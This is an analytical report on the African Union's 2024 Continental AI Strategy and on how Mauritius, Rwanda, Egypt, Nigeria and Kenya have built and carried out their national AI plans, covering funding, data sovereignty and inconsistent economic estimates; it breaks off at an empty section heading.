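# The African Union's Continental AI Strategy and African National AI Plans

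## The African Union's Continental Strategy: what it asks for and what has been done

The African Union has 55 member states across the whole continent. Their heads of state make the biggest decisions when they meet as the Assembly. The Executive Council, which ranks below the Assembly, is made up of ministers, usually foreign ministers. The African Union Commission, the secretariat in Addis Ababa, drafts the union's texts and coordinates the follow-up. In July 2024 the Executive Council endorsed the union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024), a plan of some sixty pages for what the union, its member states, companies and foreign donors should do about AI between 2025 and 2030. Its central request to governments is a national AI plan, which is a published strategy or policy for AI and normally not a law.

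The Continental Strategy is a policy document that governments neither sign nor ratify. It contains no penalties, and no state has to comply with it. The African Union has a treaty on cybersecurity and personal data, the Malabo Convention, which dates from 2014, came into force on 8 June 2023 and binds the states that ratify it, but it has no such treaty on AI. It therefore leaves member states with the "ultimate and critical responsibility" for domestication, its word for turning a continental text into national policy or law. The African Union Commission can advise governments and train their officials, but it cannot compel them to act.

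### How the text came about

Work on the strategy began in 2019, when African communications ministers met in Sharm el-Sheikh, Egypt, and asked member states to set up a working group on AI. The group was to study a common African position, a continent-wide framework for training, and a think tank that would recommend joint projects. In November 2023 the same ministerial committee, meeting in Addis Ababa, approved a conceptual framework with the main elements of a strategy. The Executive Council endorsed the framework and told the Commission to speed up work on the full text.

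The African Union Commission held open online consultations from 19 to 24 April 2024, with separate sessions on opportunities, risks, capabilities and cooperation. Each session was to have a short panel discussion followed by an hour of questions, and written comments were due by 25 April, according to the African Union's *Multistakeholder Consultative Sessions on the Development of a Continental Strategy* (2024). Seven weeks later, the ministers endorsed the finished strategy at an online meeting of more than 130 ministers and experts, according to the African Union's *African Ministers Adopt Landmark Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024). The Executive Council adopted it in Accra on 18 and 19 July.

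The drafters had only seven weeks to absorb comments from across the continent, though they already had the conceptual framework and a task force of union departments, regional blocs and UN agencies. UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, gave technical support, and its influence is clear. The strategy refers governments to UNESCO's method for assessing a country's readiness for AI, its ethical impact assessment, and its training in media literacy.

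### What it asks for

The strategy's summary lists five focus areas: benefits, risks, capabilities, cooperation and investment. The body lists six because it makes governance and regulation, which the summary places under risks, a separate area. The difference matters little because both lists cover the same fifteen action areas, which fall into four groups by purpose.

| Purpose | Action areas | Examples of proposed actions |
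|---|---|---|
| Using AI | Public services; priority sectors such as farming and health; private companies; start-ups | A regional database of AI uses in government; a centre of excellence for each priority sector |
| Building capacity | Data and computing; skills; research | Regional data pools; model curricula; a map of research gaps |
| Rules and safeguards | Governance and regulation; information integrity; ethics; safety and security standards | Model laws that states can adapt; public registers of AI systems in use |
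| Money and cooperation | Investment; cooperation within Africa; a part in global governance; partnerships abroad | A regional fund for responsible AI; two financing forums between 2025 and 2030 |

The African Union puts development first, naming agriculture, health and education as the top three sectors for AI and adding adaptation to climate change. Its examples are mostly small and practical: tools that diagnose crop disease or predict farm prices, systems that track cancer patients, software that screens children for dyslexia, and early warnings of floods and drought. To support the case for early warnings, it cites the World Meteorological Organization, which counted more than 110 million Africans directly affected by weather, climate and water hazards in 2022, at a cost of over $8.5 billion.

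All of these uses depend on capacity, meaning the electricity, networks, computing power, data, skills and institutions that a country needs to build, use and govern AI. A tool for diagnosing cassava disease needs photographs of local plants, somewhere to store them, chips on which to train a model, steady power for the chips, and people who can keep the tool working after the pilot project ends. The African Union openly acknowledges that much of this is missing. Africa had 1.8% of the world's 5,364 larger data centres in 2023, or about 97, while its share of the world's population was 15% or 18%, depending on which part of the strategy one reads. The strategy also states, without citing a source, that existing centres meet about a tenth of African demand. Power cuts are common in most African countries, and generators often serve as the main supply.

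At a policy meeting in May 2025, Selma Malika Haddadi, deputy chairperson of the African Union Commission, said that Africa has only 1% of the world's AI compute (the specialised chips and data centres that train and run AI models). In the African Union's *Africa Declares AI a Strategic Priority* (2025), Lerato Mataboge, the commissioner for infrastructure and energy, adds that Africa has 3% of global AI talent and that Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Egypt received over 83% of the continent's funding for AI start-ups in the first quarter of 2025. Continental averages therefore overstate what most African countries have.

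The Continental AI Strategy's proposals are much weaker than its account of the problems. For data centres and computing, it proposes research into what Africa needs and forums to encourage investment, but sets no target for megawatts, chips or sites. For agriculture, health and climate, it proposes largely the same measures each time, which are to name a centre of excellence, exchange experience and raise awareness. It gives no costs for any of its proposals. This is partly to be expected, since 55 governments with very different means had to accept the text. The proposals are also easy to fulfil, because holding a workshop counts as delivery.

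### The economic case

The Continental AI Strategy's case for spending money on these measures relies on a few large numbers that are less well supported than they appear. The first comes from a 2023 McKinsey report, which the Strategy cites as finding that generative AI could add $2.2–4.4 trillion a year to the world economy, although McKinsey's own lower figure was $2.6 trillion. The Strategy calculates that Africa would gain $110–220 billion a year if it captured 5% of that. The arithmetic is correct, but the Strategy gives no reason for assuming 5%.

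It looks generous compared with the estimate from AI4D (2024), a research programme with Canadian and Swedish backing, which puts African AI value at $0.4 trillion out of $16.5 trillion worldwide, or about 2.5%. That estimate also draws on McKinsey, so it can't independently confirm the total, but it is relevant to Africa's share. At 2.5%, the gain would be $55–110 billion.

The second number is inconsistent with the strategy's own figure for Africa's GDP. The African Union credits the accounting and consulting firm PwC with an estimate that AI could add up to $1.5 trillion to the African economy, "or 6% of the continent's GDP". But the strategy also gives Africa's combined GDP as about $3.4 trillion. Six per cent of that is roughly $200 billion, while $1.5 trillion is about 44% of it.

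The 2017 report, PwC's *Sizing the prize*, explains part of the confusion. Its regional breakdown has no separate entry for Africa, only one for "Africa, Oceania and other Asian markets", which PwC expected to gain 5.6% of GDP, or $1.2 trillion, in 2030. The 6% is that 5.6% rounded up, but it applies to a group of economies several times the size of Africa's.

The $1.5 trillion probably comes from a different source, the UN Economic Commission for Africa (ECA), and the drafters seem to have combined it with PwC's percentage. ECA's *UN forum unveils the wonders of artificial intelligence* (2021) reports that Vera Songwe, then head of ECA, argued that Africa could gain that sum by capturing 10% of an AI market worth $15.7 trillion. But PwC's $15.7 trillion was an estimate of extra world output, not the size of a market, and the 10% share is an assumption.

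Later estimates of AI's economic effect differ widely. AI4D projects that AI will add $2.9 trillion to the African economy by 2030. The African Development Bank expects $1 trillion by 2035, nearly a third of current output, according to WeeTracker's *AI Boom On Track To Supply USD 1 T GDP Boost* (2025). A gap this large, with the smaller sum at the later date, suggests that nobody knows how much AI will add, and the Continental AI Strategy acknowledges that evidence on AI's impact in Africa "is lacking".

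In its report, PwC expected developing countries to gain less than rich ones because they would adopt AI more slowly. This matters more for policy than any of the report's totals, because the benefits depend on capacity that most African states do not yet have and that somebody has to pay for before the gains arrive.

### Who pays, and who controls the data

Data sovereignty and data localisation both recur in African debates on this question. Data sovereignty is a state's ability to decide how others store, share and use data about its people and territory. Data localisation is a rule that companies or agencies must store or process certain data inside the country. Localisation is one possible way to achieve sovereignty, but it is not enough on its own, because a country can require local storage and still have little say over the data if a foreign firm owns the servers and writes the software.

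The Continental AI Strategy calls for AI in Africa to be funded mainly by African governments and companies, to secure "sovereign AI capabilities". It acknowledges that finance from African business is so far insignificant. Other sections therefore call for the African Union to seek money and technical help from multilateral lenders, foreign governments, philanthropists and the global private sector.

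On data the pull is stronger still. The drafters object that a handful of companies now hold most data on Africans, and they want African countries to manage their own data. They also want regional data pools and more sharing across borders, since a model trained on one small country's records will be a poor one. National data policies should "address issues of localisation", they write, without a word on whether governments should adopt it. And in a passage on foreign supercomputers they blame two obstacles for keeping African researchers off them: poor bandwidth and data sovereignty regulations. (The grammar is loose enough that they may have meant a lack of such regulations, though the plural verb points to the rules themselves.)

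A university hospital may have thousands of scans but no chips suitable for training a model on them. Under strict localisation rules, it can't send the scans to a computer abroad or pool them with data in a neighbouring state. If the law allows the transfer, the hospital gets its model, but the country loses direct control of the scans. African states could ease this conflict by letting data move freely among themselves under common safeguards and setting stricter terms for transfers outside the continent.

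The union has been moving slowly in that direction. Its Data Policy Framework, published in 2022, is a non-binding guide meant to align national data rules and create a shared African data space. The Continental Strategy adds a proposal for a regional instrument on data transfers, consistent with that framework and with the Malabo Convention. The Commission has also held a four-day exercise to validate continental frameworks for cross-border data flows, with the goal of a single digital market by 2030, according to MEA Tech Watch's *AU Advances Continental Data Governance Frameworks to Accelerate Digital Single Market*. Spiniello (2026), in *Towards a Fourth Digital Empire?*, argues that the strategy makes sense only as part of this wider body of texts. That seems right, because the strategy alone leaves the hard choice about data open. Even with perfect rules for African data flows, the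 hospital would still have to look overseas for chips as long as the continent has 1% of the world's supply.

### What existed by late 2026

After preparation in 2024, the first phase of the strategy (2025–2026) covers governance frameworks, national plans, fundraising, training, an advisory board and centres of excellence. A review follows in 2027, and the second phase, which contains the core projects, runs from 2028 to 2030. At the end of 2026, it is therefore fair to judge the strategy on whether the preparatory work has been done, since the union did not promise results in healthcare or farming by now.

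The strategy first required the Commission to produce an implementation plan. In an April 2025 statement carried by Future Media News (2025), the union said it was supporting member states "through its five-year Implementation Plan". According to the same statement, published in EU-Africa Chamber's *African Union Champions Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Africa’s Socioeconomic Transformation*, this support includes help with putting AI into national development plans and writing national AI strategies that fit together. By its own account, then, the union was using the plan within a year of the Accra meeting.

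There is less information about the promised advisory board, which was to guide the union and its members on governance and AI's social effects, and the promised African AI readiness index, which was to track each state's progress. The union's main AI announcements of May 2025 and February 2026 mention neither. Either may exist in some form, since press releases are a poor guide to what a bureaucracy has set up. But an index meant to show the public how 55 governments are doing has to be public to be useful, and the 2027 review will need one.

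The union has been more visibly active as a convener. The May 2025 meeting in Addis Ababa, which the Commission ran with Ethiopia's government and the Institute for Security Studies, drew participants from over 40 African countries and ended with a communiqué that declared AI a strategic priority for the continent. The African Union planned a second edition for its February 2026 summit. Funding has moved more slowly, and Mataboge listed the funding gap among the main obstacles at the Addis Ababa meeting. A month earlier, a summit in Kigali had proposed an Africa AI Fund of $60 billion and an Africa AI Council. In December 2025, WeeTracker reported, a manager at the African Development Bank said the bank was ready to release investment, but neither that statement nor the proposed fund amounts to a budget.

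The most concrete arrangement so far is a memorandum of understanding with the American company Google, which Mataboge signed at the union's headquarters on 17 February 2026. According to the African Union (2026), it covers AI and cloud infrastructure, skills, research, start-ups, and "policy, governance, and responsible AI frameworks". At the same time, Google announced AI training for African public officials, a goal of training 3 million students and teachers by 2030, and free access to Gemini Pro and NotebookLM, AI products that now work in languages such as Amharic.

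The case for the deal is that African governments lack trained officials and cheap access to good models, Google can supply both at once, and no African funder has offered anything similar at this scale. The Commission presents the agreement as a way to build "sovereign digital capacity", and in one sense it could be, because an official who understands AI systems will negotiate harder with the next vendor.

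The agreement raises a concern about dependence on one supplier, which would provide tools, help with cloud infrastructure, train the officials who may later regulate it, and take part in work on governance frameworks. Spiniello points out that commercial dependence and the cost of switching suppliers, along with procurement decisions and technical standards, help determine whose rules take effect abroad. Students who learn on one company's free products are also likely to build on them later. The union's announcement omits the sums involved and the important terms on where data will be stored and who may use it. The agreement serves the strategy's aims if skills and data can move to another provider when the free period ends. Otherwise, the union will have gained capacity by giving up the sovereignty it was supposed to protect.

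The African Union's documents do not set out a single position on AI, though one would make bargaining easier for a small secretariat. *Strategic paradox* (Turobov, 2025), written for the Bennett School of Public Policy at Cambridge, examined 99 African Union policy documents and public statements from 2017 to 2024. Apart from the Continental Strategy and a handful of directives, most were broader digital policies or communiqués. Turobov took them as a sign of non-binding mandates, overlapping drafts and fragmented coordination. For example, the union's development agency, AUDA-NEPAD, published a report on AI for Africa's development with a high-level panel on technology in 2021, and now has its own *AI Roadmap for Africa*. Smart Africa, an alliance that works with several partners on digital policy, has a blueprint, and the East African Community, a regional bloc, has been drafting a strategy.

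In Turobov's reading, the union writes ambitious policy because it lacks capacity, hoping that a clear vision will attract money and build institutions, even while some 590 million Africans have no electricity. This is a reasonable approach for a body without much money or legal power, but it works only if someone acts on the vision, and Turobov warns that plans can drift too far from implementation. His documents stop in 2024, before phase one began, so they cover how the union made policy but not what it has delivered since.

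National governments are mostly responsible for carrying out the Continental Strategy. When the Executive Council met in Accra, six of the African Union's 55 member states had a stand-alone AI strategy, according to the Continental Strategy's annex. Others have followed at different speeds. *Gabon Moves to Finalise National AI Strategy for 2026–2030* (Whitehead, 2026) reported on 30 November 2026 that officials and development partners had reviewed Gabon's draft and that the government was moving to finish it. A month then remained in both phase one of the Continental Strategy and the first year Gabon's strategy is meant to cover.

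## Mauritius, Rwanda and Egypt: plans that came before the Continental Strategy

The annex to the African Union's Continental Strategy lists six stand-alone AI strategies, those of Algeria, Benin, Egypt, Mauritius, Rwanda and Senegal. Mauritius published first, in 2018, followed by Algeria and Egypt in 2021 and the other three in 2023. Algeria's plan is mainly about research and training, and by 2024 the government was reviewing it because the technology had advanced. Benin's plan also covers big data and prioritises national data infrastructure, while Senegal's emphasises skills. The six do not include Kenya, South Africa and Uganda, which had dealt with AI alongside blockchain and other new technologies.

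Mauritius, Rwanda and Egypt have each since changed their plan or the institutions behind it, so readers can see what the early promises led to.

### Mauritius: a plan nobody had to carry out

A working group under the Secretary to the Cabinet wrote Mauritius's 2018 AI strategy after a month of consultations, according to Digital Watch's *Mauritius Artificial Intelligence Strategy*. The group was worried about falling productivity, moderate growth and an ageing, shrinking population. In that year's budget speech, reproduced in MBC Radio's *Budget 2018/2019*, the government promised a "new growth pole" of AI, blockchain and financial technology. It argued that digital technology lets small economies skip stages of industrial development.

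These worries help explain why the strategy covered manufacturing and agriculture, even though the Mauritian economy relies largely on services. Both sectors need workers, who become scarcer as a population shrinks. The strategy also included health care, which older people need more of, and financial technology, which builds on an industry Mauritius already has. It also covered smart ports and sea traffic management, which suit an island that trades by sea.

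The Commonwealth lists projects using AI for energy, factories and biotechnology, but also projects using blockchain for tax payments, land registration and health insurance. The working group also wanted legal changes, including a permanent ethics committee, faster progress on an intellectual property bill, and new rules for mobile payments and crowdfunding.

There is little evidence that Mauritius carried out these plans. The OECD's *Mauritius Artificial Intelligence AI Strategy* (2025), a policy database entry submitted by Mauritius's own national contact point, describes the strategy as lacking a robust implementation plan, dedicated funding and clear accountability. The working group had proposed a ten-member Mauritius Artificial Intelligence Council to run the strategy. The government announced the council in the budget speech but never fully set it up. A broader Emerging Technologies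 Council followed in 2022 but did not focus on the 2018 recommendations, partly because they needed so much money and cooperation between ministries. The OECD now lists the strategy as inactive, and nobody has evaluated it.

In *Decoding Mauritius' National AI Strategy through a Just AI lens*, Hadebe and Chetty (2025) criticise the strategy's content. They want the government to require human rights impact assessments, build gender equity and disability support into training, and measure AI's environmental footprint. These demands are reasonable, but they matter more for the plan that has since replaced the strategy.

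Mauritius launched its *National AI Strategy 2025-2030* on 9 April 2026, according to the Mauritius AI Unit's *Public AI Documents*. The technology ministry developed the strategy with five working groups. The head of Business Mauritius, a business association, chaired the core team, and the UN Development Programme says it provided key technical and strategic support. The emphasis has shifted from individual industries to public services, shared infrastructure and AI literacy for everyone from pre-school children to retirees. Health, finance, tourism and farming still appear, mostly as places to test AI.

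The most distinctive promise in Mauritius's strategy is DIVA, a virtual assistant meant to be the default way for citizens to use every government mobile service. The government is buying the official version separately and it does not exist yet, but the AI Unit has built a prototype that answers questions about three policy documents. The prototype runs on a model from Anthropic, an American company, which is slightly at odds with the strategy's call for a sovereign cloud and "technological independence". The strategy's computing plans are realistic in scale, though, and rely on chips in existing cloud systems to limit the strain on the island's power supply.

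The newspaper L'Express reports that the 2025–26 budget set aside 25 million Mauritian rupees, roughly $550,000, for a public-sector AI programme with a dedicated AI Unit. Mauritius now has a unit with staff and a budget line, which is more than the 2018 plan ever got. The money might pay for a small team and a few pilots, but it won't pay for the national computing facility, technology park and innovation fund that the strategy also proposes. The strategy's chapters on infrastructure and start-ups give no costs or dates for these, and the government says the document gives direction and doesn't mandate specific projects.

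### Rwanda: the continent's test site

Rwanda's Cabinet approved its AI policy in April 2023. The ICT ministry and the utilities regulator, RURA, developed it with three partners: FAIR Forward, an AI programme of the German development agency GIZ; The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance; and the Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution (C4IR) in Kigali. More than 120 people took part in eight workshops.

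Rwanda's economic aim is to produce technology as well as consume it, according to a case study by the International Science Council (2026). *The National AI Policy* (2023), from Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation, lists the obstacles: start-ups struggle to get computing power and finance, much data is not in digital form, and few ministries use AI. The five sectors where the ministry expects high rewards are health care, banking and digital payments, e-commerce and trade, transport, and agriculture.

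The ministry's first objective is to make Rwanda "Africa's AI Lab and Responsible AI Champion". In a statement published by the World Economic Forum, ICT minister Paula Ingabire explained that Rwanda wants to be the leading place in Africa to experiment with trustworthy AI and develop it for African conditions. Companies would come because they could test products under a regulator's supervision, find usable public data and bring in staff on a special visa for skilled people. Rwanda would gain jobs and experience, and perhaps products to export to its neighbours.

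But if Rwanda serves as a laboratory, its patients and farmers would be the first affected by mistakes, which is why the second half of the slogan matters. The policy makes RURA responsible for promoting ethical guidelines and updating them every three years. It also adds AI ethics to the duties of ministries' digital offices and lets the regulator run controlled trials, known as sandboxes, before products spread. These precautions are sensible, but the policy measures their success by how many companies and government institutions use the guidelines, which is easy to count but weak evidence that anyone is safer.

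C4IR was the first African member of the World Economic Forum's network of such centres, according to UNDP's *Assessment of Rwanda's Potential in AI and Innovation* (2026), and it helps the government design and test rules for AI and data. The ministry also gave it a central role in carrying out the plan. C4IR leads or co-leads six of the seven activities on data, including a task force on data sharing, and all six on finding and promoting AI projects for investment. One of the investment activities is to choose five national AI projects and build a working prototype of each.

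Foreign partners gave a small ministry expertise that would have taken years to build alone, but they also made part of the programme depend on organisations whose priorities and budgets Rwanda doesn't control. To address this, the policy proposed a Responsible AI Office inside the ministry, which was to open in the first year, coordinate the work and report on progress.

KT Press' *Rwanda's AI ambition takes shape as Cabinet approves new agency* (2026) reports that the Cabinet approved a national AI agency in June 2026, three years after approving the policy. The agency's remit covers development, adoption, investment and governance, and is wider than that of the planned office. The agency is a real step, but it comes late for a plan that covers five fiscal years from 2023/24. There is less evidence of results. The International Science Council credits Rwanda with notable strides in laying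 a foundation for AI in science, and the UNDP brief praises its institutions, but this praise does not show that farmers or clinics are using the technology.

### Egypt: from government projects to a national model

The Egyptian state has done more of the work itself. The government created a National Council for Artificial Intelligence in 2019. The council drafted the first strategy with the communications ministry, and the president launched it in 2021. The strategy had four parts: AI in government, AI for development, training, and foreign relations.

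Egypt's first plan argued that AI could make scarce expertise go further. The second edition, the Government of Egypt's *Egypt National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, still makes this argument. It says that software could make up for missing specialists in health care, transport and farming, and that language tools could help people who cannot read or do not know a foreign language. Those tools have to handle Egyptian Arabic as people speak it, so the government made Arabic language technology a priority instead of waiting for foreign companies.

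The second edition lists what Egypt achieved under the first. A state Applied Innovation Center, founded in 2020, works on projects in agriculture, health and the courts. The government set up a computer with 68 graphics processors, the chips commonly used to train AI. This is useful for research, but leading AI companies use many thousands. The government also built a system that transcribes spoken Egyptian Arabic, which courts have used to produce minutes. Its reported accuracy is 94.1%. If that figure refers to words, the system gets about one in seventeen wrong, so a clerk still has to check the record.

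Training was the broadest part of the programme. Egypt opened a university of informatics, added AI faculties elsewhere and started courses for children from the fourth grade up. It also adopted a charter for responsible AI in 2023. This account comes from the government, which mostly lists what it launched. It does not compare the results with the 2021 plan's targets or say how many people finished the courses and found work in AI.

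The council issued the second edition on 22 January 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Council for Artificial Intelligence unveiled second edition of National AI Strategy*. ChatGPT and its rivals had appeared since the first edition, and the drafters reorganised the plan around what a country needs to build AI: governance, technology, data, infrastructure, companies and talent. They want an AI law, a regulator to enforce it, a centre for responsible AI, and domestic data to stay in the country.

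The new centrepiece is a national foundation model, a large general-purpose model that others can adapt. The detailed actions are more modest than the name suggests, as the Applied Innovation Center would set up a department, collect Arabic data for priority sectors and fine-tune existing language models (train them further for particular jobs). This is probably the better plan, because it costs far less than training a large model from scratch and could still produce something a hospital or ministry can use.

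The second edition also has far more numbers.

| Target for 2030 | Basis given for the number |
|---|---|
| 7.7% of GDP | A PwC report on AI in the Middle East |
| 26% of the workforce benefits from AI tools | An IMF article on AI and the world economy |
| 36% of the public has access to AI products | An Ipsos opinion survey |
| 30,000 AI experts | Staffing in leading countries, scaled to Egypt's population |
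| More than 250 AI companies | Austria has 195 and Ireland 221 |
| More than 10% of businesses use AI | 8.83% in Austria and 7.88% in Ireland |
| 6,000 AI publications a year | Twice the current number |
| A national AI fund of $430–860 million | Countries that are catching up spend 0.1–0.15% of GDP |

The government took the goals in the top three rows from other people's forecasts and survey results. Egyptian officials can't be held responsible for a number that PwC calculated for its own purposes. The summary gives 7.7% as the contribution of the whole information and communications sector, but a later chart gives it as the contribution of AI. Amr Talaat, the communications minister, also gave it as AI's share in September 2025, according to Ahram Online's *Egypt targets 7.7% AI contribution to GDP by 2030* (2025). The progress Talaat described at the same event was in outsourcing, where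 exports had grown by 80% to $4.3 billion.

A government can influence the other targets more directly, but their figures are inconsistent. The strategy describes 30,000 experts as a doubling, which implies about 15,000 today, but its notes put the number at 1,401. From that base, Egypt would need a twentyfold increase in five years. The range for the fund does not fit its formula either. If $430 million is 0.1% of GDP, then 0.15% is $645 million, and $860 million would be 0.2%. The fund is a target based on what other countries spend, and the strategy does not show that anyone has set the money aside.

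### Rankings, and what can be checked

Egypt ranked 52nd in the Global AI Index, a ranking of countries' AI capacity by the news company Tortoise Media, and wants to be 45th after one year, 32nd after three and 20th after five. Austria and Ireland appear in Egypt's notes because they were in the index's top 20. Egypt also built its own scorecard of 89 indicators, drawn from several international indexes. It gives itself 43.6 points out of 100, below all six countries it chose for comparison, and plans to reach 81.7 in five years, compared with South Korea's current score of 86.1.

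Governments also quote the Government AI Readiness Index from Oxford Insights, a British consultancy. Egypt reports a rise from 111th in 2019 to 62nd in 2023. Mauritius cites the 2025 edition, which places it among Africa's leaders, with relatively strong scores for governance and digital infrastructure. The index measures whether a government has the conditions for using AI well, such as a strategy, laws, data, networks and skills, but not whether public services have improved. Because a published strategy counts towards the score, a country can climb by writing a plan and doing little with it. Rwanda's policy has the same weakness, because it uses the country's position in an index as the indicator of whether it is recognised as a leader in AI.

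A plainer test is whether a commitment has a number, a deadline, a body responsible for it and a budget.

| Plan | Number | Deadline | Responsible body | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mauritius, 2018 | No detailed plan for delivery | Short, medium and long term | A council that was never fully set up | No dedicated funding |
| Mauritius, 2026 | None for computing or start-ups | Regional leadership by 2029; literacy phases have no dates | AI Unit | 25 million rupees in the 2025–26 national budget |
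| Rwanda, 2023 | Few; most indicators have no target value | Five-year calendar from 2023/24 | A lead institution for nearly every activity | In the full policy, but not in its summary |
| Egypt, 2025 | All six headline goals | 2030, with stages after one and three years | National council overall | A target for a fund, with no allocation shown |

Rwanda does best on this test, although Egypt's figures are more impressive. Rwanda's activities are numbered up to 73, and nearly all of them name a responsible ministry or agency. The five national AI projects come closest to passing in full. They have a target number, lead bodies and scheduled dates, and the ministry says the full policy includes budgets. Most of the other activities lack a target value, so Rwanda could report progress on training professionals, for example, however few it trained.

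Egypt has the reverse problem. The tables for its first five initiatives, on regulation, international cooperation, the national model, research and patents, list 15 actions. Each action has a deliverable, such as a law or a grants programme, but the tables have no columns for the responsible body, deadline or funding. The council did promise to assess national AI capacity at least once a year, so the first assessment was due in January 2026. Publishing it would let Egyptians compare the score with the government's one-year goal of 55.1 points.

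## Nigeria and Kenya: newer plans and the control of data

Nigeria and Kenya finished their AI strategies in 2025, after the African Union endorsed its own. They are two of the four countries that attract most of Africa's funding for AI start-ups, and both governments want more of the value of AI, and of the data behind it, to stay in their countries. Nigerian legislators have introduced several bills for this purpose. Kenya's ministry plans to tighten the rules on where organisations keep data and to leave an AI law until later.

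### Nigeria: AI for a trillion-dollar economy

About 120 Nigerian experts from home and abroad drafted the country's AI strategy at a four-day workshop in April 2024. In August the government released a draft from the Federal Ministry of Communications, Innovation and Digital Economy, the *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2024* (2024). Ozibo (2025) reported in *Nigeria launches National AI Strategy to drive AI development and productivity* that the strategy was launched in Lagos in April 2025. The ministry published the final *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025), which covers 2025 to 2029, on 19 September 2025.

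Digital Policy Alert lists the strategy as adopted on that date. Yet in March 2026 Tech Economy's *Nigeria AI strategy* (2026) described it as ready for rollout but still awaiting final approval from the National Assembly. The strategy is non-binding, so a vote would add political weight but no legal duties. The delay did affect the content, as most of the web sources in the final text were accessed on 13 June 2024, fifteen months before publication.

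The strategy supports President Bola Tinubu's goal of a trillion-dollar economy, which would be several times Nigeria's present output. An AI industry can't supply much of that, since the 2024 draft expected the Nigerian AI market to reach $434.4 million in 2026, or about 0.04% of a trillion dollars. Nearly all the gain would have to come from AI making farms, hospitals, banks and government offices more productive. Bosun Tijani, the communications minister, makes this argument in *NAIS @ 2 Years Impact Story Ecosystem Compilation* (2026), a progress review from the government's National Centre for AI and Robotics (NCAIR).

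The strategy's approach to managing risk draws on a framework from NIST, the US standards institute, according to *Nigeria's AI Governance Approach* (Buza and Taha, 2026). Under NIST's method, an organisation decides who is responsible for risk, works out whom a system could affect, measures problems such as errors and bias, and then fixes, limits or withdraws the system. This method is voluntary, but a Nigerian data protection directive that took effect in September 2025 requires organisations to assess high-risk processing of personal data, test AI tools in low-risk settings, monitor them in use, and stop using them if they can't reduce the risks enough.

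NCAIR's review, published in April 2026, gives a picture of what is running.

| Area | Aim | Reported by April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Skills | Basic AI skills for 70% of the young workforce; technical training for 3 million people | 700,000 people reached, including 135,000 in the 3 million programme |
| Compute | Infrastructure is one of the strategy's five pillars | More than $1.6 billion for data centres, including a 100-megawatt campus in Lekki |
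| Languages | AI models that work for Nigerians | N-ATLAS, a government-backed multilingual model; over 6,000 hours of speech data |
| Research and start-ups | New Nigerian products and companies | 12 billion naira for research clusters; a 100 million naira start-up fund with Google |

The figure of 700,000 is ambiguous because NCAIR calls these people "reached" in one place and "AI-trained" in another. Half of them come from a Microsoft programme. The programme to train 3 million people began in November 2023. After almost two and a half years it had trained 135,000, or 4.5% of its target, including people who studied cybersecurity or software engineering. Another 1.8 million people were in the pipeline.

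Most of the money is private. NCAIR counts $1.85 billion in investment commitments, including $235 million for the first phase of a data centre by the telecoms company MTN and $22 million from the American company Equinix. The start-up fund is worth about $70,000 at the exchange rate implied elsewhere in the review. Balogun, in BusinessDay, cites a 2025 report on African AI policy that found Nigeria strong on implementation but short of committed financing. Tijani cautions that the strategy did not cause everything in the review, and data centre companies would probably have wanted to build in Lagos anyway.

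Nigeria has no AI law, although its legislators have proposed several. A Senate bill from February 2025 would create a National AI Commission, and a House bill from October 2025 would set rules for developing and using AI. The National Assembly has also published a bill that provides for enforcement orders, annual impact reports on AI systems and supervised trials. Adaramola, in *Nigeria moves toward comprehensive AI regulation*, takes these attempts as evidence that Nigeria strongly favours regulation. But legislators were still debating the bills in July 2026, according to Buza and Taha, and would have to reconcile several overlapping proposals for a regulator before passing a law.

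### Kenya: worried about technology companies, and dependent on them

Kenya's ICT minister, William Kabogo, launched the country's strategy in March 2025 and promised that Kenyans would be "architects of our digital destiny", according to the ministry's *Kenya's Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy 2025-2030 launched at the KICC, Nairobi*. The European Union and the German government paid for the work, as the Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data notes in *Kenya launches national AI strategy*.

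The *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* (2025), from Kenya's Ministry of Information, Communications and the Digital Economy, has three pillars: digital infrastructure, data, and research and innovation. Governance, skills, investment, and ethics and inclusion support them. The ministry wants Kenya to lead the region in developing and selling AI, especially small models that run on cheap devices and work in local languages. Planned uses include a maternal health chatbot and audio farming advice.

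The drafters held interviews, focus groups and town hall meetings. The strategy reports that many participants worried about data colonialism, the idea that foreign companies take data from poorer countries, build products from it elsewhere and keep most of the profit. Participants also objected to Kenya's reliance on foreign data centres. In response, the ministry plans to strengthen data residency requirements (its term for localisation), classify data collected from Kenyans and regulate who can use it.

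The strategy acknowledges that automation could displace many workers in manufacturing, farming and services. People at the town halls asked the government to consider a welfare system for them. The action plan offers training and a review of employment law, but no welfare scheme. The ministry counts Kenya's existing outsourced data labelling work as a national strength, but its interviewees complained that many Kenyans were stuck in such entry-level jobs.

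Interviewees said large technology companies had disproportionate influence and took opportunities from smaller Kenyan firms. The ministry would give local AI products priority in government purchasing, which could help. But it lists investments by Microsoft, Google, Meta, Huawei and Nvidia among Kenya's strengths, and it plans more partnerships with global companies. Its stakeholder analysis is hard to reconcile with the government's concern about corporate power, because it says developers, researchers and investors "must be involved", while regulators, including the data protection and competition authorities, are only to be kept informed.

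The Standard's *Kenya bets Sh152 billion on AI to become Africa's technology hub* reports that implementation would cost 152 billion shillings, about $1.18 billion, and that the government has not fully worked out how to pay for it. The ministry's targets include three data centres suitable for AI and a national factory for AI chips within five years. The factory is implausible because an advanced chip plant can cost many times the strategy's entire budget, and the ministry itself describes Kenya's electricity and water supplies as inconsistent. The data centres are more plausible, partly because Kenya has geothermal power and a commitment from Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 to a $1 billion digital initiative.

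Kenya had some pieces in place before the strategy's launch, including a chatbot that answers questions about data protection and a national data centre at Konza, a planned technology city. Since then the government has adopted an implementation roadmap. Buza and Taha report that its draft policy on AI and emerging technologies was out for public consultation in July 2026. The strategy calls for light regulation first and an AI act "as AI matures". The Robotics Society of Kenya had prepared an earlier bill in 2023, but it was still a draft with little support when the strategy came out.

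Public services are still far from meeting the goals of the language plans. In *AI for eGovernance*, Amol and Wanzare (2026) examined eCitizen, the state platform that offers more than 22,000 services. They found that it was mostly in English, with Swahili usually limited to page headings, and had no audio for people who can't read. Their evidence on users comes from a convenience sample of only 17 people, but the language findings can be checked on the website itself.

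### A hospital, patient records and a foreign cloud

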